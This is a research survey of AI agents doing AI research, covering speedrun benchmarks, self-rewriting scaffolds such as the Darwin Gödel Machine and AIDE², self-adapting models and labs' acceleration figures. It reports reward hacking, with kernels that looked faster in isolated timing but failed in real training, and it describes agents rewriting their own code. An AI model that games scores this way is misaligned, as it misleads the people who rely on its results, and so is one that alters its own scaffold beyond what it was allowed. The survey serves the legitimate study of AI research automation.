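The last column divides the number of steps saved by 690, the gap in steps between the baseline and the human claim. For Fable 5, this is 564 ÷ 690. An agent could claim a result only if its average loss over eight fixed seeds beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and came back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that helped together although each did harm alone, and one re-test saved 31 steps.

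Some agents also built small simulations to avoid wasting a training run. Kimi K3 used one to find constants that made Muon's matrix approximation almost exact. When it trained a model with them, the loss was slightly worse, 3.2890 instead of 3.2868, so the simulation was misleading. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

### Why the results disagree

METR's agents had a much harder starting point, because people had already made the code they were given more than 30 times as fast. Prime Intellect's agents started from a baseline without the large improvements that contestants had since made. Of the two models in both tests, Opus 4.8 cut training time by 1.5% in METR's and training steps by 8.3% in Prime Intellect's, while GPT-5.5 cut them by about 1% and 1.7%. Time and steps also aren't directly comparable, because a method that needs fewer steps can still take longer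 if each step involves more work.

How the agent compares with humans also depends on which human record is used. In May, when Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported an earlier experiment, the best human result was 2,990 steps. Fable 5's run would have easily beaten that, but it closed only four-fifths of the gap to the latest human claim as of August.

Part of the difference is due to newer models. After 24 hours, Opus 4.8 had closed 16% of the gap and Fable 5 had closed 41%. METR's study included neither Fable 5 nor Opus 5, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change the study's conclusions.

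Fable 5's run took about 1,700 chip-hours, while METR's agents could use more than 3,800 (32 chips for five days), so compute budgets do not explain METR's low figures. The budget of about 500 chip-hours in Intology's test may have limited its agents, however. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or 8% of the gap, so picking the best one overstates the performance of every model in the table.

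It is harder to rule out that the models recalled existing methods from their training. METR started some runs from the 12th speedrun record, set in November 2024, but discarded them because the models could recall later records. Opus 4.7 described one of its changes as a known speedrun improvement. No model showed recall of anything after the 78th record. Prime Intellect's agents could not look anything up, but they may have recalled papers or contest entries from their training, and all their successful techniques resembled published methods. Such recall is useful to a developer who has overlooked a published method, but much less useful to one who has already tried everything in the literature.

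Every tester also has some stake in the outcome. Karpathy was reporting on his own project. Intology makes Locus, an agent that shares credit for one speedrun record, so it benefits if general-purpose agents score low. Prime Intellect provides computing power and has its own scaffold, Prime Agent. Kimi K3 did better with Prime Agent than with Kimi's own scaffold. Prime Intellect has published its code and records of the runs, so others can check them. METR's horizon builds on a model by two of its own researchers, in which agents run out of ideas before people do.

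### Research questions without a score

In all these tests, a computer can check whether the agent has made progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such an automatic check. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on each paper to grade the results. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

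The agents ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault in the scaffold. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

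The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had first considered, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

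The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. This is limited evidence that agents can judge research better than they can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

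Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions using their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. They have not yet tested Fable 5 or Opus 5. They also do not know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. These failures matter less if most of it comes from improving scores.

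### Choosing training data

Much of the past gain in efficiency may have come from better data, so agents that could improve training data would be valuable. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models that had only been pretrained. An agent searched a public library for datasets in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming, chose examples, trained the model on them and studied its mistakes. It did this for five rounds, with up to 15 million tokens in each. The final scores came from questions the agent never saw.

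Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points, or 9.2% in relative terms. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and an open scaffold with a DeepSeek model lowered it by 0.3. Scores in medicine and programming rose, while those in mathematics tended to fall. The largest gain was in medicine, where the score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, partly because training taught the model to end its answer with the letter of an option, which the original model often failed to do.

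More rounds did not reliably help. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, an earlier round scored higher than the last on the scores the agent could see. The agents added fewer new datasets in later rounds, and they did not adapt their choice of datasets to the model they were training. Two runs of the same agent shared 24% of their datasets on average, whether the runs trained the same model or different ones.

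The scaffold made a large difference. The same DeepSeek model gained 4.3 points with Codex's scaffold, 2.6 with Claude Code's and 0.2 with the open one, although Wang and colleagues ran each only once. Agents could only select existing data, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether they could create better data.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents can beat experts at first and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the lower ones. In their formula, λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples:

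apples remaining = λe^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only the human can. Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast for the same money. With spending in thousands of dollars, let *r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1. Starting from a full tree, each alone would pick:

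| Spending | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 38% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is a little over $5,000. Beyond that, running more copies of the same agent achieves almost nothing, because they have already found the improvements they are capable of finding. A stronger model that could find 60% of all the possible improvements would still add another 20% of the original total.

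The cheapest plan is to use the agent until its next dollar brings no more than a human's would, and then switch. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on the agent reaches:

(1/*r*_A) × ln[λ(*r*_A − *r*_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)*r*_H)]

In the example this is ln 6, or about $1,800. With a $10,000 budget, a developer who spends that much on the agent and the rest on people gets 71% of the apples, compared with 63% from spending it all on people. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so the agent provides a one-time jump.

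The model fits RE-Bench well, and it fits the older AI models in METR's study, which found few or no gains and then stopped. It fits newer AI models less well. METR found that their gains kept growing by roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Progress slowed sharply in both cases but didn't hit the firm limit that the model predicts. Improvements probably vary gradually in difficulty, with no sharp line between those an agent can find and those it can't.

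There is also some evidence that stronger models can achieve better results. After six days of work, GPT-5.6 Sol was still behind what Fable 5 had achieved in one. But if almost all the models had the same ideas, as Prime Intellect reports, then what a model can achieve must depend on its skill at testing ideas properly as well as its ability to think of them.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated in April 2026 that agents could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same text they put the figure at about a month. METR's later result for Opus 4.8 was lower, at $3,300, or 22 hours of work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. One possible reason, based on Cunningham and Shetty's model, is that some of the easiest improvements were gone because agents had already contributed to the code METR started from.

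The model's weakest assumption is that making one improvement doesn't affect the others available. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, later rounds often undid earlier gains, which cannot happen in the model. In Prime Intellect's experiment, one improvement sometimes made another possible. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after other parts of its recipe had changed, and Kimi K3 improved its recipe by deleting two earlier improvements that a new one had made unnecessary. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can also change which improvements are available. A new optimiser or architecture gives agents new settings to tune, so they may have more to find after each human advance even if their own abilities stay the same.

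## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold or weights

An agent that can edit another model's training code can also edit the code it runs on itself. Most experiments of this kind change the scaffold, because it consists of ordinary program files and a change takes effect without retraining. The loop has four steps:

1. An agent reads the scaffold's code and its recent test results, then proposes a rewrite.
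2. The rewritten agent attempts a set of tasks.
3. If it scores better than the current version, it takes that version's place.
4. The next rewrite starts from the new version.

If the improved agent writes the next proposal, it might find better improvements than its predecessor could, as Good's argument requires. If the same agent writes every proposal, the loop is an ordinary search like AlphaEvolve's, applied to a scaffold.

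### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a self-improvement loop around a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores the code, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The team graded each improver by the quality of the code it returned on sample tasks, then gave the improver its own code to improve.

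The sample task was to infer a hidden rule from ten-bit strings, some of them wrongly labelled. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new examples rose over the first few rounds. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

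With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. Some of GPT-3.5's rewrites replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. This kind of loop therefore needs a model that can already rewrite the improver without breaking it.

The scoring function also has to be written carefully. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues did not think their scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand. They also did not call the system full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

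### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with coding tests. The first agent had two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a language model read the records of an agent's failures and suggested a new feature, and the agent added it to its own code.

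On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. For example, later agents could edit single lines instead of whole files, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

The system keeps every version that can still edit code, and any of them can become the parent of a new one. The chance of selection is proportional to:

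σ(10(*α* − 0.5)) ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's success rate, *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. An agent that solves half the tasks starts out about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them, but it loses that advantage once it has produced nine working agents. The search therefore keeps returning to versions that looked mediocre at first. Scores fell twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

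Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every rewrite, the gains tapered off early, which is direct evidence that improved agents can be better at making further improvements. Each run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so the runs are hard to repeat. But three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs with a fixed rewriter vary as little, a 10-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

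The first agent was deliberately simple, though, which left many easy improvements. The best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent people had designed for SWE-bench, and worse than the best proprietary ones. Its advantage also depended on the model and the test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold the system found on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the scaffold it found on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

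People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. Some other systems relax such limits. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces their rewrites, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### AIDE² and its two loops

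Those systems learned to write software in general. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. They call their system AIDE², and they work at Weco AI, which sells such agents.

In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits code to improve a visible score. Its tasks involve training models, devising algorithms for hard combinatorial problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. Each task has a fixed dollar budget for both the language model and the experiments, so a rewritten agent can't score higher by spending more. When the money runs out, the agent submits one solution, and the system scores it on hidden data. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores.

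In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The system accepts the rewrite only if it gets a higher grade. Hidden scores affected these decisions, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran properly had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores.

The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and started from a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-built agent scored 0.749. About three-fifths of the gain was therefore needed to match the human-built agent.

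Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. These counts alone are weak evidence that the agents improved. If 100 agents received random grades with no upward trend, the record would be broken about four times on average (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2), and the three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites. The grades were also noisy. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, and the average accepted rewrite added only about 0.011.

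### Results on outside tests

Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence. The team compared the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on four of them:

| Test | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests (rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests (percentile, 0–1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
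| FML-Bench, machine-learning research code (% improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting (skill gained) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors on each of the first three tests. Its advantage over the human-built agent was clear only on ALE-Bench, where even the starting agent roughly matched the human-built one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the final and human-built agents differed by about one standard error or less. The forecasting task was unlike any of the selection tasks, so the result there looks impressive, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent.

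Much of the improvement came from how the agent used its earlier attempts. The starting agent put all of them into each prompt, and some runs ended when the prompt outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more money for experiments. It also divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, whereas the starting agent always worked on its best solution so far.

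Other changes did less for research ability. One new rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the outside tests, they found that it had never changed which solution was chosen. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed every test case if one crashed. The fix may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher, although it cannot explain the gains on the outside tests.

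The final agent also did better on a test of reward hacking, which is raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote kernels and timed them in isolation, and the team then put the kernels into real training programs. A kernel counted as a hack if it crashed there or lost more than half of its apparent speed-up. The hack rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent, though the last two rates differ by only three cases out of 38.

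A better scaffold can partly make up for a weaker model. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 showed no clear gain from the final scaffold. Strong models can benefit from other changes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites only an agent's memory, including its stored skills and record of progress. The system raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on a customer-service test from 72.4% to 87.9%. But people designed the memory system, so the rewriting doesn't account for all of this gain.

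### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals. The improved agents wrote none, so the run could not speed up in the way Good described. In this respect it resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent did all the rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge for three more. All six runs started with the same research agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one.

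The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, which might mean that it searches more efficiently. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the runs varied so much, and more runs would have been too expensive. Either agent could still be modestly better. The test shows that an agent from an automated search could do the rewriting without an obvious loss of quality, and it is hard to match a product that took two years to develop.

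AIDE² improved how existing language models are used, without changing their weights. Any improvement in how models learn would have to come from the research that the better agent went on to do.

### Models that choose their own training data

A model can also help to change its own weights. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, this takes the form of a system called SEAL, in which a model learns to write its own study notes:

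1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, mostly conclusions that follow from the text.
2. For each set, a training program updates a copy of the model on the notes, changing only a small set of added weights.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system then trains the original model to write more notes like those that led to the best answers.

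The team tested a 7-billion-parameter model. This table shows the share of questions it answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time or from 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
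| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model thus learned to write notes that worked slightly better for it than those of a much larger model. With 200 passages, though, most of the improvement came from having any notes, and learning to write better ones added only 2.8 points.

In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to vary its training examples and set its own learning rate for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the team chose because the model could solve them with the right settings, and human-designed settings solved all eight.

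SEAL has several weaknesses:

- Each new update damages some of what the model learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.
- Two standard methods of reinforcement learning were unstable, so the team used a simpler one that imitates the successful notes.
- Scoring one set of notes takes 30–45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a model each time. With 50 passages and five sets of notes for each, one round takes two to three hours if the system scores them one after another.
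- Every passage needs questions with known answers, which most text does not have.
- After two rounds of training, further rounds brought little.

*STABLE* (2025) addresses the forgetting by testing each update and rejecting or shrinking those that do too much damage. AIDE² applies the same safeguard to code. But a harmful scaffold rewrite is easy to undo, whereas damage from many small weight updates can build up before a test reveals it.

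SEAL also barely changes the learning algorithm. People wrote the procedure that changes the weights, and the model supplies the data and sometimes a few settings. Better notes could still be valuable if text becomes scarce, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest using SEAL to generate pretraining text. They have not tested it at that scale, where scoring each candidate would take far longer.

### Whether these loops level off

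*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a simple reason to expect diminishing returns. If quality starts at *V*₀ and has a maximum of 1, future gains cannot total more than 1 − *V*₀, so if they continue forever, they must shrink towards zero. An agent that solves half the tasks on a test can gain at most 50 percentage points, however often it rewrites itself.

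This is true of any score with a maximum, so it does not tell us how soon progress will slow down. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think the timing depends on which changes an agent can reach. The gains run out if that set stays fixed, but a scaffold rewrite might enlarge it without changing the model. For instance, an agent could write a tool that runs tests in isolation, then make repairs it previously couldn't check. The researchers assume that the model's weights still eventually limit the gains.

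Their experiments study agents that revise their work on a task, not agents that rewrite themselves. Two Claude models had four attempts at each of 55 software problems. Over the three attempts after the first, the stronger model's average score rose by 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029. But the average includes problems the model had already solved, whose scores could not improve, and the unsolved problems were harder. The gains might therefore have shrunk even without a fixed limit on what the agent could achieve.

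Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at OnCorps, the software company where they work. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of altered code fell as the session went on. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers used AI tools. From one saved change to the next, the amount fell by about 23% with AI and 14% without it. The researchers acknowledge that the data therefore cannot show why AI sessions level off. People usually make large changes first and then polish, and a programmer who finishes one task this way can still invent something new the next day.

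More agents may not help much if they share the same weaknesses. In the same experiment, the team compared 30 runs that had different instructions but used only two models, both from one company. A majority of the runs failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and every round had at least one problem that no run solved.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment to test whether a scaffold can let an agent solve problems that it could not solve before in any number of attempts. It would keep the model fixed and add abilities one at a time, such as running tests, searching code and writing reusable tools. In AIDE²'s forecasting test, the improved agents found much the same solution in every run, while the starting and human-built agents each found a comparable one in at most one run. In this case, the new scaffold seems to have made agents much more reliable at finding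 a solution that was already possible without it, rather than making a new one possible.

The self-rewriting systems have not run long enough to settle the question. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in its first 47 steps and two in the next 52, but new records become rarer over time in any sequence of noisy scores. Between steps 47 and 85, the agent improved clearly on ALE-Bench and hardly changed on the other three outside tests. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep finding improvements.

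## What AI laboratories and researchers report

The experiments described so far used small models or public tasks. The companies that train the largest models can observe AI working on their own code, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures about it. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, and only a few measure how much faster the models improve as a result.

### How much code AI writes

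As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts lines of production code and considers its figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that nobody typed by hand. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

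Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Line counts are even less useful for measuring progress in learning algorithms, because the value of a change has little to do with its length. When Kim and colleagues raised weight decay thirtyfold, they changed one number. By contrast, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes do not help a model learn, and Anthropic gives them as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they did not save anyone four years of work.

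Anthropic reports that human review of this code has become a bottleneck. Claude now also checks each change. In a test on past changes, its review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

More code can still mean more research. If a researcher's output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double that output. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher can do. But a laboratory's progress also depends on having chips for experiments.

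### The 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

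Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. If the faster program does the same arithmetic on the same processor, the original can have used at most about 2% of the processor's capacity (100% ÷ 52). For the larger Apertus model, better use of the chips could yield at most a 3-fold to 5-fold gain. AI has gained far less on code that experts had already tuned. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and Opus 4.8 made the NanoGPT speedrun 1.5% faster.

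The test is good for comparing models with one another, because they all start from the same code, but less good for comparing them with people, because Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could do in a month. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun took almost two years to achieve a 31-fold speed-up. The test also mostly rewards better use of the processor. A new learning algorithm might need less text or fewer training steps, and a model could score very well on this test without being able to find one.

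### Agents that devise training methods

In another experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had to find a training method themselves. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method on this scale:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in about a week. Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%.

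The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled labour, the two researchers' week would have cost around $12,000, so the agents' compute cost about 1.5 times as much. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

The agents had better ideas than the two researchers for raising this score, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That is the most important limitation for developers, because they need ideas that work at full scale.

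Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a sensible next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed the model only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It favored Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

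The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, which favours the model. In a separate set of 127 cases where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a research session contained equal numbers of both kinds of case, a model with Mythos Preview's score would win about 42% of the time.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude rater placed the work on a scale from AL0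 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). "Leads" means AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none reached AL5.

One weakness is that Claude rated itself, using records that outsiders cannot see. Even accurate ratings would not measure the speed-up. If the percentages are shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude leads took no time while nothing else changed, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time needed for another 64%, the work would go 2.4 times as fast.

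In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI made a similar announcement that month, claiming to have built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told a reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

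OpenAI's own data show that agents often need human direction on long tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It includes time agents spend duplicating each other's work or pursuing bad ideas.

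The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had grown too, so the agents may not be the only cause. Chips seem to be scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models that month, the computing power used by certain training experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, though perhaps less valuable ones. If chips are scarce, agents that only supply more ideas will increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

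### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them. The first answers in this table, now out of date, come from a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong about an earlier system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The last two answers come from informal Slack polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

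| Survey | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system card | Heavy users of AI | Median 2-fold, mean over 3-fold |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, using Mythos Preview | Median about 4-fold |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6-fold |
| October 2026 | Staff using the best internal model | About 12-fold |

The March survey, which had the most careful wording, asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That excludes extra work such as the 800 fixes. Even so, Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

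Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a survey of how staff used the company's models, saying that the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse, and the framing was poor.

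People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a May 2026 note about another survey, METR (2026) reported an average overestimate of 40 percentage points. METR could make this comparison only because it had also timed people working with and without AI. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal since then.

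Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat its earlier experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study needed 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

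METR does not trust these numbers, for several reasons:

- Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it would have helped most.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
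- Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long the original task had taken.

The first two problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The people who rely on AI most, who surely include researchers at AI laboratories, have become the hardest to study.

### Whether Anthropic's models improve faster

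A laboratory can avoid these problems by measuring how quickly its models improve instead of how productive its staff feel. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

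The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

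The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines benchmarks, like that of Ho and colleagues. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

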